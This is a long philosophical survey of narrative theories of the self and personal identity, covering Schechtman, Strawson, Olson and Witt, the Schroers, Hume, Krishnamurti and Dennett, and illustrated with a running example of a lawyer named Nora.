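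One person's life may therefore contain several selves in succession. Suppose Nora remembers how much she wanted to win at the tax firm but can no longer feel that desire. She would be the same person as the lawyer, with the lawyer's debts and promises, but arguably a different self. Schechtman thinks it is usually better if the two narratives coincide, because people have to live with obligations they took on when they felt differently. She also thinks that selves overlap, and that a part that seems gone may only be dormant.

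Mackenzie and Poltera find the requirement for selves too strict, because people can also feel estranged from what they are like now. For example, Nora winces at her own jokes while she is making them. They recommend dropping the demand for a unified story and borrow Hilde Nelson's description of a self-narrative as a "hodgepodge" of fragments that may conflict.

Schechtman has since narrowed her claims about narrative. In the interview she stands by "something like the narrative view" to explain why we hold each other responsible, but she no longer thinks it can explain our literal persistence, for which she has a different theory. In *Morality is nothing but a story we tell ourselves*, she separates two claims about moral identity. The first is that nobody can be a moral agent without a self-narrative, and the second is that the content of someone's narrative determines their moral character.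 She argues that the second claim need not mean we are whoever we say we are, partly because the story has to make sense to the people who hold us to account. On this view, a man who tells himself he is generous is not generous if his friends have never known him to pay for a round of drinks.

According to the podcast *Selfy Stories*, Schechtman's paper *Glad it Happened* argues that we see our lives both from the perspective of the moment and from a longer-term one. Someone might look back and be glad of a failure that was only miserable at the time. Schechtman has also resisted making narrative wholly a matter of choice. In *Narrative and Personal Identity*, her 2022 symposium with Mark Schroeder, he proposes that each of us is "the protagonist in the best story of your life". She replies that he still puts too much weight on agency and too little on the body.

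### Strawson against narrative

The best-known attack on all these theories is Galen Strawson's *Against Narrativity* (2004), in which he rejects two theses. The descriptive thesis is that people ordinarily experience their lives as a story or a collection of stories. The ethical thesis is that they need to do so to live well or to be persons in the full sense. Someone could accept either thesis without the other. Jean-Paul Sartre, for example, accepted that people turn their lives into stories but thought they deceive themselves by doing it.

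Strawson's argument relies on a distinction between two temperaments. Diachronic people naturally think of the self they now are as something that existed in the more distant past and will exist in the more distant future, while episodic people do not. Strawson uses "self" to mean an inner mental presence, not the whole human being. Henry James described one of his early books as the work of "quite another person than myself", but he did not doubt that the same human being had written it.

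Strawson reports that he is Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat and can still see the water rushing up towards him, but he has no sense that this happened to the self he is aware of now. R.B. felt this way about his memories only until he recovered from his accident. Strawson, however, thinks the feeling is normal for people like him and doesn't make them less capable of love or loyalty. He mentions Montaigne, who complained of a terrible memory but was famous for a friendship. Strawson also thinks it is literally true that his present self did not fall out of the boat. But, as with D.B.'s imagined duplicate, a feeling cannot establish who existed in the past.

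Strawson objects that the descriptive thesis is either trivial or false, depending on what "narrative" means. Some narrativists say that even making coffee is a narrative, because you have to think ahead and do things in the right order. If that is enough, everybody lives narratively, but the claim is trivial. It is also trivial to say that every life can be told as a story, since even dogs and horses can be the subjects of excellent biographies. The thesis is interesting only if it means that people see their own lives as stories. But that is false of Strawson, who says that he has "absolutely no sense" of his life as a narrative and no interest in what he has made of it.

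He then asks what seeing one's life as a story would involve, and finds three tendencies that go beyond being Diachronic:

- Form-finding is looking for large-scale patterns or unity in one's life.
- Story-telling is fitting one's life to a recognised kind of story. It is one way of finding form.
- Revision is unconsciously changing the facts to improve the story.

Strawson thinks people may have any mixture of these tendencies, apart from the link between story-telling and form-finding, and he believes he has none of them. He does not claim that stories must be false. John Dean, who testified about his conversations with President Nixon, got many of the words wrong but was largely right about where everyone stood. But Strawson thinks revision is very common, and he cites research suggesting that every conscious act of remembering alters the memory. He concludes that the more often you tell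 your story, the further you are likely to get from the truth about yourself.

This last argument proves less than he wants, because if every act of recall alters a memory, then recalling the boat as an isolated scene alters it too. The finding is a reason to dwell less on the past, whether or not one turns it into a story.

The dilemma is more serious. It applies to Schechtman's 1996 theory because she wrote that people must think of their lives as having the form of a "conventional, linear narrative". Strawson observes that he is not really a person by this standard. Schechtman distinguished persons from selves partly in response to him. Under this distinction, he can have the narrative of a person, since he knows he is a human being with a past and accepts that he must keep his promises.

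Recognising that one's past creates obligations is a more substantial requirement than planning a cup of coffee. Someone who could never see why a promise she made last year concerned her now would lack something that most of us regard as essential to being a responsible adult. So the requirement is neither trivial nor obviously too demanding. But it probably has little to do with stories, since a person can know what she has promised, and why, without seeing her life as having a plot.

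### Is there a good Episodic life?

Mackenzie and Poltera defend the ethical thesis by describing what happened to Saks when she was psychotic. "Random moments of time follow one another," she wrote, with nothing to connect them. Every sight, thought and memory drew her attention equally, and she could not tell which were real. She lost touch with her past and future, and with her friends. Mackenzie and Poltera call this genuinely Episodic experience. They argue that Strawson cannot be nearly as Episodic, since he can form long-term intentions and remember what has happened to him. They are especially sceptical of his claim that some Episodic people experience the self as lasting only about a second.

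Mackenzie and Poltera also think that Saks's recovery supports their view. Saks finished a degree at Oxford and another at Yale while in and out of hospital, and she credits both medication and talking to a psychoanalyst. Strawson holds that a patient can learn that childhood events caused her present troubles without any story, just as she might learn that a scar came from falling out of a pram. Mackenzie and Poltera answer that such knowledge will not help unless it also changes how she understands herself. Saks had thought that taking medication would stop her from being her authentic self, and she managed her illness better once she accepted it as part of who she was.

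However, Saks had lost far more than the sense that her present self existed last year. She could not put events in order or separate them from delusions, and Strawson can do both. Her illness shows that people need to organise their experience in time, which he never denied. Mackenzie and Poltera do not think we must see our lives as stories of a recognised kind or try to unify them completely. They therefore disagree with Strawson mainly about whether someone can flourish without feeling that her past and future are hers.

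Strawson's evidence that people can live without a narrative sense of self is mostly his own case. Mark Robert Taylor (2024), in *Spectator to One's Own Life*, complains that philosophers have accepted this report too readily. Schechtman, for example, said she did not doubt it for a moment. Strawson claims to speak for a large group, but he identifies its other members mainly from the books of dead writers. Taylor thinks the clinical evidence counts against Strawson. Soldiers in acute combat shock cannot put what happened in order, and therapists try to help them do so. The psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs describes borderline personality disorder as a fragmentation of the narrative self, in which patients live too exclusively in the present and often feel empty. Taylor also does not think Buddhists support Strawson's view, because they hold that the lasting self is an illusion that takes long practice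 to overcome, whereas Strawson reports that he never had it.

Taylor is right that one philosopher's description of himself is weak evidence about everyone else. But clinics are a poor place to look for contented Episodic people, who have no reason to go. In *'Against Narrativity' Reconsidered*, Hyvärinen says that he also identifies easily with the description of an Episodic person, though he thinks Strawson relies on too conventional an idea of narrative. Strawson holds that neither temperament is better, but *What's Missing in Episodic Self-Experience?* points out that he never says in detail what being Diachronic is like, which makes the comparison hard to assess.

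### Waiting for the ending

Camp (2024), in *Stories and Selves*, raises an objection to the narrative view that applies even to people who love stories about themselves. A story's ending determines which earlier events were worth mentioning and what they meant, which Camp calls "retrospective necessity". If a self is the main character in the story of a whole life, what that self is like depends on an ending that has not happened yet.

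If Nora stays with the Quakers until she dies, her first meeting was the turning point of her life. If she leaves at forty and goes back to tax law, it was the start of a brief detour. At thirty-five she cannot know which it was, and unless her future is already fixed, there is no fact yet about which it was. On the strongest version of the narrative view, there would then be no fact yet about who she is.

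Camp argues that this also makes a life story a poor guide to action. Nora needs to decide now whether to take a job in another city, and she can use her life story to decide only if she guesses how it ends. A reader of a novel can trust that the author has a conclusion in mind, but Nora can trust that her life has a planned ending only if she believes in a God who plans it. Guessing also hides other possible endings from her. In the film *On the Waterfront*, a former boxer thinks he is nobody because he never became the contender he could have been. Camp thinks this danger is worst after trauma, when a terrible event may seem to be what the person's whole life was about.

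A narrativist could reply that Nora's identity at thirty-five depends on her story as she understands it then, including the ending she expects. She would then have an identity at thirty-five, though it could change if her expectations did. But a narrativist who says this gives up the idea that her life as a whole makes her who she is. The reply suits Mackenzie and Poltera, who ask only for fragments that partly fit together. It suits MacIntyre less well, because he thinks no one can say whether the quest succeeded until it ends.

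Camp accepts storytelling but treats stories as one kind of "frame", a device for deciding what to notice and how to respond. Other frames do not depend on an ending. Nora can call herself a Quaker, which is true of her today whatever happens later, or use a metaphor and call herself a snowplough. A friend can pick out a telling detail, such as that she irons her tea towels. Each of these frames has its own risks. A label may reduce someone to a type, and a metaphor gives little definite guidance. Camp also thinks that people can shape themselves without any frame, as a sculptor works on a block of stone, through daily practice in how they see and respond to things. This is close to William James's advice on changing habits.

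### What psychologists have found about life stories

Psychologists have studied life stories since the 1980s, and their work bears on Strawson's descriptive thesis. Dan McAdams, a leading researcher, looks back on his career in *Narrative Identity and the Redemptive Self* (McAdams, 2022). He usually conducts long interviews in which he asks people to think of their lives as a book, divide it into chapters, and describe scenes such as a high point, a low point and a turning point.

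In *Stories of Commitment* (1997), McAdams and three colleagues compared 40 adults who were unusually committed to helping the next generation with 30 who were less so. The committed group told more stories in which something bad led to something good. Nora's account of her wasted years at the firm would fit this pattern. Such results show that people's stories differ in ways that go with how they live, but not that people see their lives as stories when nobody is asking, because the interview has them divide their lives into chapters. Strawson could presumably complete such an interview, and he accepts that any life can be the subject of a good biography.

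The ability to tell a life story also takes time to develop. Young children learn to talk about the past largely by reminiscing with their parents. Tilmann Habermas and Cybèle de Silveira collected life stories from 102 people aged 8, 12, 16 and 20, and reported in 2008 that the older participants were better at connecting events by time, cause and theme. This is a difficulty for the stronger versions of the narrative view. An eight-year-old may be stubborn, kind and very fond of horses, and her parents would say they know exactly who she is, although she cannot yet explain how one part of her life led to another.

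Some researchers measure differences between adults more directly. In 2017, David Hallford and David Mellor published a questionnaire on how aware people are of having stories that tell them who they are. In *How individual differences in autobiographical memory relate to morality*, Cárdenas-Egúsquiza, Rubin and colleagues (2026) used a test of how people experience their memories, including how coherent the memories are as stories and how much they matter to the person's life story. Both instruments treat a narrative outlook as something that people have to different degrees. This fits Strawson's view that people vary, but it does not support his suggestion that they fall into two radically opposed types.

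There has been less research on whether people need such an outlook to be good. Cárdenas-Egúsquiza and colleagues, who ran four studies with at least 239 participants each, note that psychologists had scarcely examined what people's memories of their own lives contribute to moral identity. MacIntyre and Taylor reached their conclusions about the good life without this kind of evidence, and Strawson rejected those conclusions without it too.

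## Whether a narrative can make someone persist

Schechtman no longer thinks a life story can explain why someone literally goes on existing, but some other philosophers think it can. Jeanine and Robert Schroer give narrative the role that psychological continuity has in Parfit's theory. If they are right, the story Nora could tell about leaving the tax firm helps make her the same woman who worked there, as well as the sort of woman she is.

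### The Schroers' criterion

Schroer and Schroer treat person stages as literal parts of a person, as Lewis does. In their view, an earlier stage and a later one belong to the same person if and only if:

1. there is narrative continuity between some of the mental states or actions of the two stages;
2. these states are causally related in the right way; and
3. there is no branching.

Only the first condition is new. Narrative continuity consists of overlapping chains of narrative connectedness, which is psychological connectedness plus an explanation the person could give. For example, if someone watches a Chicago Bulls game and later remembers it, the memory and the experience are psychologically connected. They are also narratively connected if the person could explain what the game meant in their life, perhaps that it was a reward for finishing something difficult and still reminds them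 of what they can do.

The person does not have to rehearse this explanation, as long as they would give it if asked. It must also connect the experience with their sense of where they have been and where they are going. The Schroers imagine two men making coffee. Perry can say only that he wants some and that he grinds the beans first. Larry makes it every morning because the smell brings back breakfasts with his parents, when he felt safe. Only Larry has a narrative explanation, so the requirement is not as trivial as Strawson feared. It is still not very demanding, because Larry's story about coffee need not fit with anything he would say about balancing his chequebook.

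Most of what people do is not part of any such story. Suppose Nora also fed a neighbour's cat on the Tuesday of her first Quaker meeting, and has nothing of interest to say about the cat. The Schroers would still say that she fed it, because a narrative link to some of the states of an earlier stage makes all the states of that stage hers. A memory theorist can similarly say that remembering part of an afternoon makes the whole afternoon one's own.

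Stories also end, which revives Reid's objection. At forty, a woman may have no explanation that reaches back to what she did at five. But if she has one that reaches back to eighteen, and at eighteen she had one that reached back to five, a chain connects her to the child. Different stories can supply different links. One of the Schroers had spent nine years living out the story of a marriage, seven years living out the story of a career in philosophy, and about five hours living out the story of a day for shaking off the winter gloom.

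### Shakespeare reincarnated

Olson and Witt (2019) argue in *Narrative and persistence* that narrative theories of persistence face grave objections. They start with the simplest version, which they call pure narrativism. It holds that a past or future being is you if and only if a self-narrative, or a chain of them, identifies you with that being. Suppose you become convinced that you are Shakespeare reincarnated. You got the details from history books but have forgotten reading them, and you can explain at length how your years at the Globe shaped your character. Your story is sincere and coherent, so pure narrativism implies that you are Shakespeare.

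Narrativists cannot exclude this case by requiring the story to be accurate. If your story includes winning the sack race at your primary school in 1963, we can check it only by finding out whether the child who won was you, which the theory was supposed to tell us. Olson and Witt think Schechtman's reality constraint has the same defect. It excludes Shakespeare only if we already know that people cannot come back from the dead, which is a fact about what it takes for them to persist.

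The theory works better if it requires people to really remember the events in their stories. Nothing Shakespeare experienced caused your apparent memories in the right way, so you are not him. Like Shoemaker's definition of quasi-memory, this requirement does not presuppose identity. Olson and Witt call the amended theory impure narrativism. The Schroers' causal condition has the same effect, so the Shakespeare case does not refute their account. But causation, not narrative, then distinguishes Shakespeare from the man who only thinks he is Shakespeare.

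### Before the story starts and after it stops

The memory condition creates a new difficulty. Few children can work past events into a story before they are about four, and few people ever remember anything from before they were two. If Nora extends only as far back as the first remembered event in her story, she did not exist before her second birthday. Olson and Witt stress that the child who was born and learned to walk was then a different being, who could never have become Nora, and not just Nora before she became a person. On this theory, if a child dies of pneumonia at eighteen months, the death neither kills a person nor stops any existing being from becoming one. It only prevents a person from coming into existence, much as contraception does.

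Psychological theories have a milder version of the same problem, since they imply that none of us was ever a five-month-old foetus. Their defenders have grudgingly accepted this. But a toddler has beliefs and desires that can link her to the child she will be next week, so psychological theories can include her in Nora's life.

Impure narrativism also implies that people could end their existence without any physical injury. Suppose that Nora, through hypnosis or drugs, lost every disposition to tell stories about herself but kept her memories and character. No narrative would then connect her with her past. Olson and Witt imagine a captive who drops her stories just before her captors torture her to death. On this view, she would cease to exist and escape the pain, but someone with all her memories would take her place, conclude that the trick had failed, and suffer the torture.

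The Schroers may be able to avoid this result. If the captive resolved on Monday never to name a friend, and could have explained why, then on Tuesday, without her stories, she might still stay silent because of that resolution. Her resolution and her silence would be psychologically linked, and the Schroers require an explanation of only some of the states involved. The explanation she could have given on Monday might therefore be enough to make the woman who suffers on Tuesday the same person. But this reply would not cover a man with advanced dementia who has been unable to explain anything about himself for years. He may still recognise his daughter and hum the songs he used to sing to her, but on the Schroers' account he would have ceased to exist, because no narrative would link this month to last.

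### Sigmund's two beginnings

People's stories about their childhoods change. Olson and Witt give the example of Sigmund, who was born in 1856 and told his first stories about himself in 1860, going back to 1859. As an adult he develops stories that go back to 1858. If he has existed for exactly as long as his stories cover, then he began to exist in 1859 according to the first stories and in 1858 according to the later ones, and both can't be true.

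This is Reid's contradiction in another form. The adult's stories identify him with both the four-year-old of 1860 and the two-year-old of 1858, so by transitivity the four-year-old is the two-year-old. But the four-year-old's own stories do not include the two-year-old, so the two are not the same person.

Olson and Witt's last objection is that people do things first and tell stories about them later. If the date when Nora began to exist depends on how far back her stories will eventually reach, then she could cause herself to have existed at three by adopting a new story at twenty. Olson and Witt call this backwards causation. If changing the past were this easy, we should also be able to prevent the loss of the library at Alexandria. Metaphysicians disagree about whether backwards causation is possible even in time travel, and none of them thinks it happens in every childhood.

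A narrativist might reply that later events often make new descriptions of earlier ones true without affecting them. If a woman wins a Nobel Prize at sixty, her mother gave birth to a future Nobel laureate, but winning the prize did not change the birth. The comparison works only if there was something in the past for the later description to fit. In the prize case there was a baby, but on impure narrativism Nora's story at twenty is supposed to determine whether Nora was there at all.

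### Complex, social and weak narrativism

Olson and Witt consider three ways to repair the theory. One, which they call complex narrativism, takes account of all the stories Sigmund ever has and dates his beginning by the one that goes back furthest. This removes the contradiction but doesn't address the other objections. They also find it arbitrary, because nothing was wrong with the stories he told at four, and it is unclear why later ones should take precedence over them.

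This criticism seems too harsh. Sigmund's first stories omitted 1858 without ruling it out. Like a chain of memories, a chain of stories can run forward from the four-year-old to the adult, whose stories cover both children, and then back to the two-year-old. Narrativists already need such chains to answer Reid, so they can answer the Sigmund objection without adding anything to their theory.

Social narrativism also counts the stories that other people tell about us. Nora's parents can remember her birth, so she no longer comes into existence at two, and their stories may keep her in existence if she loses her own. But she would still cease to exist if everyone else dropped their stories about her too. The theory also doesn't avoid backwards causation, because other people's stories still come after the events.

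Many narrators are also more likely to disagree. If half of Sigmund's relatives date his beginning to 1856 and half to 1858, the theory gives no way to decide between them. The Shakespeare problem also returns, because the theory has to drop the requirement that people remember the events in their stories. If a whole village becomes convinced that a new baby is its late schoolmaster and raises him on stories of his earlier life, social narrativism seems to imply that the baby is the schoolmaster.

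Weak narrativism holds that narrative continuity is sufficient for persistence but not necessary. This allows Nora to have been a baby and to survive the loss of her stories. Olson and Witt object that the view does not explain what makes her the same person as the baby. It does not rule out that she was once Shakespeare, since it gives no conditions that a past being must meet to be her. Some other kind of continuity has to cover infancy and dementia, and they ask why that kind should not also cover the years in between. They also think the problem of backwards causation remains, because the stories Nora tells in middle age would determine when in early childhood narrative continuity took over from the other kind.

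They compare weak narrativism with the view that psychological continuity is sufficient but not necessary for persistence, which they say almost no one holds. Papers have since defended that view, including *The Hybrid Account of Personal Persistence*. Its account is complete in a way that weak narrativism is not, because it requires either biological or psychological continuity. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, Harold Noonan's *Personal Identity and the Hybrid View* (2021) also counts either as sufficient.

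A narrativist could copy this and say that people persist through either narrative or biological continuity. Neither kind would have to take over from the other, so this would also remove the remaining backwards causation. But narrative would then matter only when someone's mind was separated from their organism, as in a brain transplant, and psychological continuity already accounts for those cases.

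### Adding temporal parts

The Schroers combine the narrative view with the view that people have temporal parts. Olson and Witt leave open whether this helps, but it seems to answer the charge of backwards causation. The stages of a three-year-old exist whatever anyone says later. Nora's story at twenty determines only whether those stages belong to the same person as her present stage. Lewis accepts something similar when he says that next month's operation determines how many people are in Nora's chair today.

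The late beginning also becomes less alarming, because the toddler's stages and Nora's are all parts of one human life, and the theory picks out the stretch that forms a coherent story. But as Olson and Witt point out, questions about persistence then become questions about which of these temporally extended objects our names and pronouns refer to. When Nora points to a photograph of a baby and says "That's me", she does not seem to be using "me" for something that began two years after the baby was born.

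Muñoz Corcuera (2021), in *Narrativism, Reductionism and Four-Dimensionalism*, argues that the Schroers' use of stages is circular. Robert Schroer has suggested that a stage might last one second. During that second it has beliefs, desires and intentions, so it looks like a very short-lived person, and the Schroers would be explaining persons in terms of persons. They could follow Lewis and say that a stage is not a person if it belongs to a longer continuous series. Muñoz Corcuera replies that a being who existed for only one second would be a person, and would itself consist of shorter stages, and so on without end. He notes that Lewis explicitly denied reducing persons to anything more basic.

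This objection weakens the Schroers' claim to have reduced persons to something simpler. It weakens their criterion less, because a criterion can explain what joins short stretches of a person's life into a longer one without explaining what a person is.

### The person-life view

Schechtman's own theory of literal persistence, which she presented in *Staying Alive* (2014), gives stories a smaller part. Bělohrad (2014), in *On Schechtman's Person Life View*, explains that she identifies persons by the kind of life they lead. A typical person life has three strands:

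- a biological and mental development from infancy through adulthood to old age;
- dealings with other people, such as family, friends and teachers; and
- the institutions and customs that make this development and these dealings possible.

Schechtman treats the strands as a cluster. They normally support one another, but no single strand is necessary or sufficient for the life to continue. In the niin & näin interview *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, the interviewer mentions her comparison of identity to a piece of music, whose structure unfolds over time.

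A baby has a place in such a life. People name her, dress her and talk to her, and they can tell her story until she is able to. Someone with severe dementia has a place in such a life too. The view therefore does not imply that a person begins only when she can tell her own story, or that Nora would die if she lost her stories. Sigmund's changing recollections do not affect when he began, because his family treated him as a person from the start.

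Schechtman no longer uses persistence to decide how much blame or concern someone deserves. When the police find a man stabbed to death, they first want to know who did it, and then whether it was self-defence. Her theory concerns the first question and picks out what she calls a practical unit, the individual about whom it makes sense to ask the second. As 3:16 AM's *The constitution of selves locke and the person led view* reports, she thinks persons as wholes can be held responsible for what they do, though not at every time in their lives. A baby can therefore be the same person as an adult who will be responsible for her actions.

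Bělohrad thinks that Schechtman's theory unifies our practical concerns but has trouble with the beginning and end of life. An eagerly awaited foetus may have a name and the beginnings of a story, while another, whose mother ends the pregnancy early, has neither. Schechtman counts patients in a permanent vegetative state as persons partly because relatives visit them, play them music and mark their birthdays. But families also wash and dress the dead, carry out their wishes and talk to them at the graveside. Bělohrad finds no sharp line between these practices and the care of patients, and he thinks nobody would accept that people survive cremation and fade as their friends forget them. *Are there dead persons?* accepts that on this view the dead remain persons and counts this in the theory's favour, because many of our practices treat the dead as beings we can wrong.

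These practices show that we can have duties to the dead. But a widow who keeps a promise to her husband normally knows that he no longer exists, so her behaviour is poor evidence that he persists.

Bělohrad also doubts that Schechtman is still discussing numerical identity. Schechtman accepts that, metaphysically, there may be only particles in various arrangements, and she calls identity literal if ordinary facts, rather than convention, settle questions about it. On his reading, she has explained how our practices relate to things that those practices define, but has not shown that the practices track a single being that exists independently of them.

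### A story without a narrator, or no claim about persistence

In a symposium with Schechtman, Mark Schroeder proposes that you are the protagonist in the best story of your life. This proposal is also about identity in the strict sense. He thinks the usual objections show only that narrative identity does not need a narrator. A text can have a best interpretation that no interpreter has found, and he thinks a life can likewise have a best story that nobody tells.

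If a person's story is the best one that could be told about her, whether or not anyone tells it, Nora's infancy can belong to her story although she has forgotten it, and she cannot end her life by ceasing to tell it. Nor does the best story change when Sigmund remembers more. But we cannot judge which version is best until we have specified which events the story must cover. If they are simply the events of one organism's life, the organism determines when Nora begins and ends, and the story only makes sense of what happens in between.

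Olson and Witt recommend the more modest approach of using narrative only to answer the characterization question. This avoids all their objections, because the theory then makes no claim about when people begin or end. Nora's story could still explain why leaving the firm was so important to who she is, even if she is an organism that persists as a cat does.

### Two people with one past

Fission is another test of whether narrative can settle any question about persistence. When surgeons put Nora's two hemispheres into different bodies, Lefty and Righty inherit the same story. Each can explain how a Quaker meeting led Nora to leave a tax firm, and each has plans that grew out of hers. Their stories will soon differ, but the part they share gives no reason to identify Nora with one rather than the other.

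The Schroers' first two conditions might even make Lefty and Righty the same person, since a chain runs from Lefty back to Nora and forward to Righty. Schroeder interprets Locke's theory as having this result, with one person spread across two bodies. The Schroers avoid the result by borrowing the non-branching clause from psychological theories, so their account inherits the clause's difficulties. They add that a narrativist could instead adopt Lewis's answer or Parfit's, replacing psychological continuity with narrative continuity.

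They do have an advantage over Anthony Rudd, another narrativist, who treats an extended narrative as something like a soul that we cannot break down into stages. If only one patient can have Nora's narrative, it seems that no physical fact could show which one has it, and asking them would not help.

Altshuler suggests a different way to deal with fission. He considers the idea that someone is a single individual because of the end towards which their life as a whole is directed. Lefty and Righty have different ends, so they are different wholes. Each whole includes Nora's years before the operation, much as two buildings at his college share a basement without being one building. Nora can then be the same whole as Lefty and also as Righty, although Lefty is not Righty.

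The non-branching clause implies that Nora's life stops at the operation, whereas on this suggestion it continues twice. But the basement is part of each building and not identical with either. Similarly, if Nora is only the part the two lives share, she is neither Lefty nor Righty. If two whole lives were already under way before the operation, then there were already two people, as Lewis says. Different ends also do not seem to be what makes the patients two. If both wanted only to go back to the charity, and both died at ninety, they would still be two women competing for the same job.

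Altshuler does not think this approach supports the narrative view anyway. He argues that a story makes a life coherent by including only some of its events, so it cannot be what unites everything in that life. In his view, stories help people interpret themselves and decide what to do, but they express a person's identity rather than constitute it.

Muñoz Corcuera (2020) gives a more distinctively narrative answer in *Las teorías narrativas frente a los casos de duplicación*. He holds that identity results from a negotiation between a person's own story and the stories other people tell about them. His example is Bill, one of three identical triplets. After a car accident, one hemisphere of Bill's brain is transplanted into each of his brothers' bodies, and both patients claim to be Bill. His wife will not be married to two men, his employer needs to know which patient to expect at work,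 and the hospital needs to know whom to charge. Muñoz Corcuera thinks that these practical demands would force society to reach an agreement, probably through a court case and then a law. *Persistence Narrativism and the Determinacy of Personal Identity* (2020) likewise uses the social side of narrative to defend the belief that identity is always determinate.

The agreement would be a convention, but Muñoz Corcuera denies that it would have to be arbitrary, since the parties could have good reasons for it. For example, one patient might also have received Bill's brainstem, or be the only one who can speak or who feels that he is Bill. These reasons break the tie between the patients, and most of them would also count under Nozick's closest continuer theory. The reasons specific to the social view are less convincing. Muñoz Corcuera allows that if Bill's relatives believe for religious reasons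 that his brothers never died, they might treat the patients as the brothers, and that this would be a reason to think that Bill did not survive.

Before the operation, however, Bill wants to know whether he will wake up. It is hard to believe that this depends on his relatives' religion or on a law that nobody has passed yet. Bělohrad makes a similar objection to Schechtman's person-life view, on which the outcome of fission would depend partly on how people came to treat the two patients. Muñoz Corcuera replies that a settled law would shape people's own sense of what they could survive, so they would not experience it as imposed from outside. This might well make later patients calmer, but a law could do that even if it was wrong.

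The Schroers' criterion differs from a psychological theory with a non-branching clause in one kind of fission. Suppose Righty has Nora's memories and desires but too little language to explain any of them, while Lefty can explain a great deal. On the psychological theory, Nora does not survive. On the Schroers' criterion, if Nora's explanations from before the operation do not link her to Righty, only Lefty is narratively continuous with her, so there is no branching and Nora survives as Lefty. But if a speech therapist later taught Righty to tell her story, there would be branching, and Lefty would stop being Nora.

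Every narrative link is also a psychological link, so without fission the two theories can disagree only about people who have psychological links to their past but no narrative explanations to go with them. Requiring an explanation can only reduce how long these people count as persisting. They are toddlers, patients with advanced dementia and others who cannot tell their own stories, and most of us have no doubt that they persist.

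## The self-image: fiction, model or cause

Nora thinks of herself as a Quaker who gave up money for useful work and is still too fond of a cruel joke. This is her self-image, the representation a person has of who they are, accurate or not. She would have one even if her continued existence did not depend on any story about her life. Philosophers disagree about what a self-image represents. Some think it represents nothing more than a human being and a stream of mental states, and that we mistake the image for a thing. Others think the image helps to produce what it represents, because people who think of themselves as Quakers tend to behave like Quakers.

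### Hume on the imagination

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that we have no idea of a self that stays the same throughout life. He thought that every real idea comes from an impression, such as a sensation or a passion. An idea of a lasting self would need an impression that lasted as long, and he held that there is none. When he looked into himself, he found only particular perceptions, such as heat or cold, love or hatred. He concluded that a person is "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions". He compared the mind to a theatre, but added that we have no notion of the place where the scenes appear.

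Hume then had to explain why everyone believes otherwise. He argued that following a series of closely related things feels almost the same as watching one unchanging thing, so we take the series for a single object. We call a ship the same after years of repairs have replaced much of its timber. We even say that a parish has rebuilt "the same church" when the old one was brick and the new one is stone. If the changes become hard to ignore, we invent something hidden that stays the same, such as a soul. Hume called the identity we ascribe to the mind "fictitious".

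The perceptions in one mind are related by resemblance and by cause and effect. Memory adds to the resemblance, since a memory is an image of an earlier perception. Memory also shows us the chain of causes, which we then extend to times we have forgotten. Hume asks who can say what he was thinking on 11 March 1719, and points out that nobody takes such forgetting to mean that a different person lived through that day. He therefore thought that memory mostly reveals our identity rather than producing it.

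A year later, in an appendix to the *Treatise*, Hume wrote that this account no longer satisfied him. He could not explain what unites our successive perceptions in thought or consciousness. He blamed two principles that he could neither give up nor reconcile: that distinct perceptions are distinct existences, and that the mind never perceives a real connection between distinct existences. The two do not contradict each other, so scholars still argue about what was bothering him. One difficulty is that the imagination can move from one perception to the next only if both are already in the same mind. Nora's imagination does not move from her thoughts to her brother's, however similar they are. Hume could say that causes link her thoughts to one another, but causes also link one person's thoughts to another's, an objection that Vasubandhu's critics could have raised against Hume.

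### Krishnamurti on the thinker

The Indian speaker Jiddu Krishnamurti was more interested in why people are in conflict with themselves than in identity over time. In *Action without the authority of the image*, a talk from 1971, he gives the example of someone who reacts to being called a fool because he already has an image of himself as not a fool. Krishnamurti traces such images partly to schooling, which teaches children to measure themselves against each other by marks and examinations. In *Can We Be Free of Images?*, he says that thought builds the image from memory to protect itself.

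His more unusual claim is that whoever looks at these images is also an image. Suppose Nora notices her habit of mocking people and decides to get rid of it. In *The Observer Is Also an Image*, Krishnamurti says that the Nora who disapproves consists of memories, training and influences, just as the Nora who mocks does. He regards her as one more image, which has set itself apart from the others and believes itself permanent. In his words, "the observer is the observed". A struggle between the two then only produces more images. He rejects psychological analysis for the same reason, since the analyser examines each image by means of another.

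Like Skinner's account of the nail-biter, this account has no inner judge separate from what the person has learned. But judgments formed by past experience may still be sound. Nora's disapproval comes from years of Quaker meetings and from seeing people's faces fall, and it has some effect on what she says. Krishnamurti also says that awareness reveals all this and is not a higher self, which leaves room for something that notices images without being one.

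### Dennett's center of narrative gravity

In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Daniel Dennett compares the self to an object's centre of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity has a position but no mass or colour, and it is not one of the chair's atoms. Even if a machine's centre of gravity always moved exactly as one of its atoms did, it would be a mistake to say that they were the same thing. A centre of gravity can also move in ways no atom could. If you stick bubble gum on the handle of a jug, the jug's centre of gravity jumps to a new position without passing through the points in between. Dennett calls the centre of gravity a "theorist's fiction", but a respectable one, because it helps us predict which lamps will fall over.

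He thinks that a self is an abstraction of the same kind, which we use to make sense of human beings, including ourselves. We are all "virtuoso novelists" who try to fit what we do into one good story, and the self is its main character. Someone who looks for the self in the brain makes the same mistake as someone who looks for an object's centre of gravity among its atoms.

Dennett uses an imaginary novel-writing machine to answer the objection that a fictional character needs a real author. Its designers switch it on and it prints "Call me Gilbert", followed by what reads like Gilbert's autobiography. The designers did not invent Gilbert, and Dennett stipulates that the machine is not conscious. He then puts the machine on wheels and gives it a camera. If someone hits it with a baseball bat, the story soon has somebody hitting Gilbert with one. If it gets stuck in a closet, it calls for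 help and later sends a thank-you note signed "Gilbert". Dennett holds that there is still no self inside, only a machine whose activity we can interpret as the life of a self. He thinks a human brain likewise creates a character without knowing that it is doing so.

Fictional characters differ from real people in that some questions about them have no answer. Dennett borrows an example from David Lewis and asks whether Sherlock Holmes had three nostrils. Holmes did not, because readers may assume that his nose was normal. But the question of whether he had a mole on his left shoulder blade has no answer, because only the stories and reasonable inferences from them could settle it, and they don't. Aristotle either had such a mole or didn't, even if nobody will ever know which.

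Dennett would agree that the human being called Nora either has such a mole or does not. His point concerns questions about who she is. Suppose she wonders whether, at thirty, she wanted to be a partner for her own sake or to please her parents. If nothing she did or thought at the time favoured either answer, then on Dennett's view neither is true, though she may settle on one later. Dennett compares this to asking John Updike for another novel about the youth of his character Rabbit. Updike would invent the answers to his readers' questions rather than reveal what he had known all along. If the new book contradicted the old one, neither version would be the true one.

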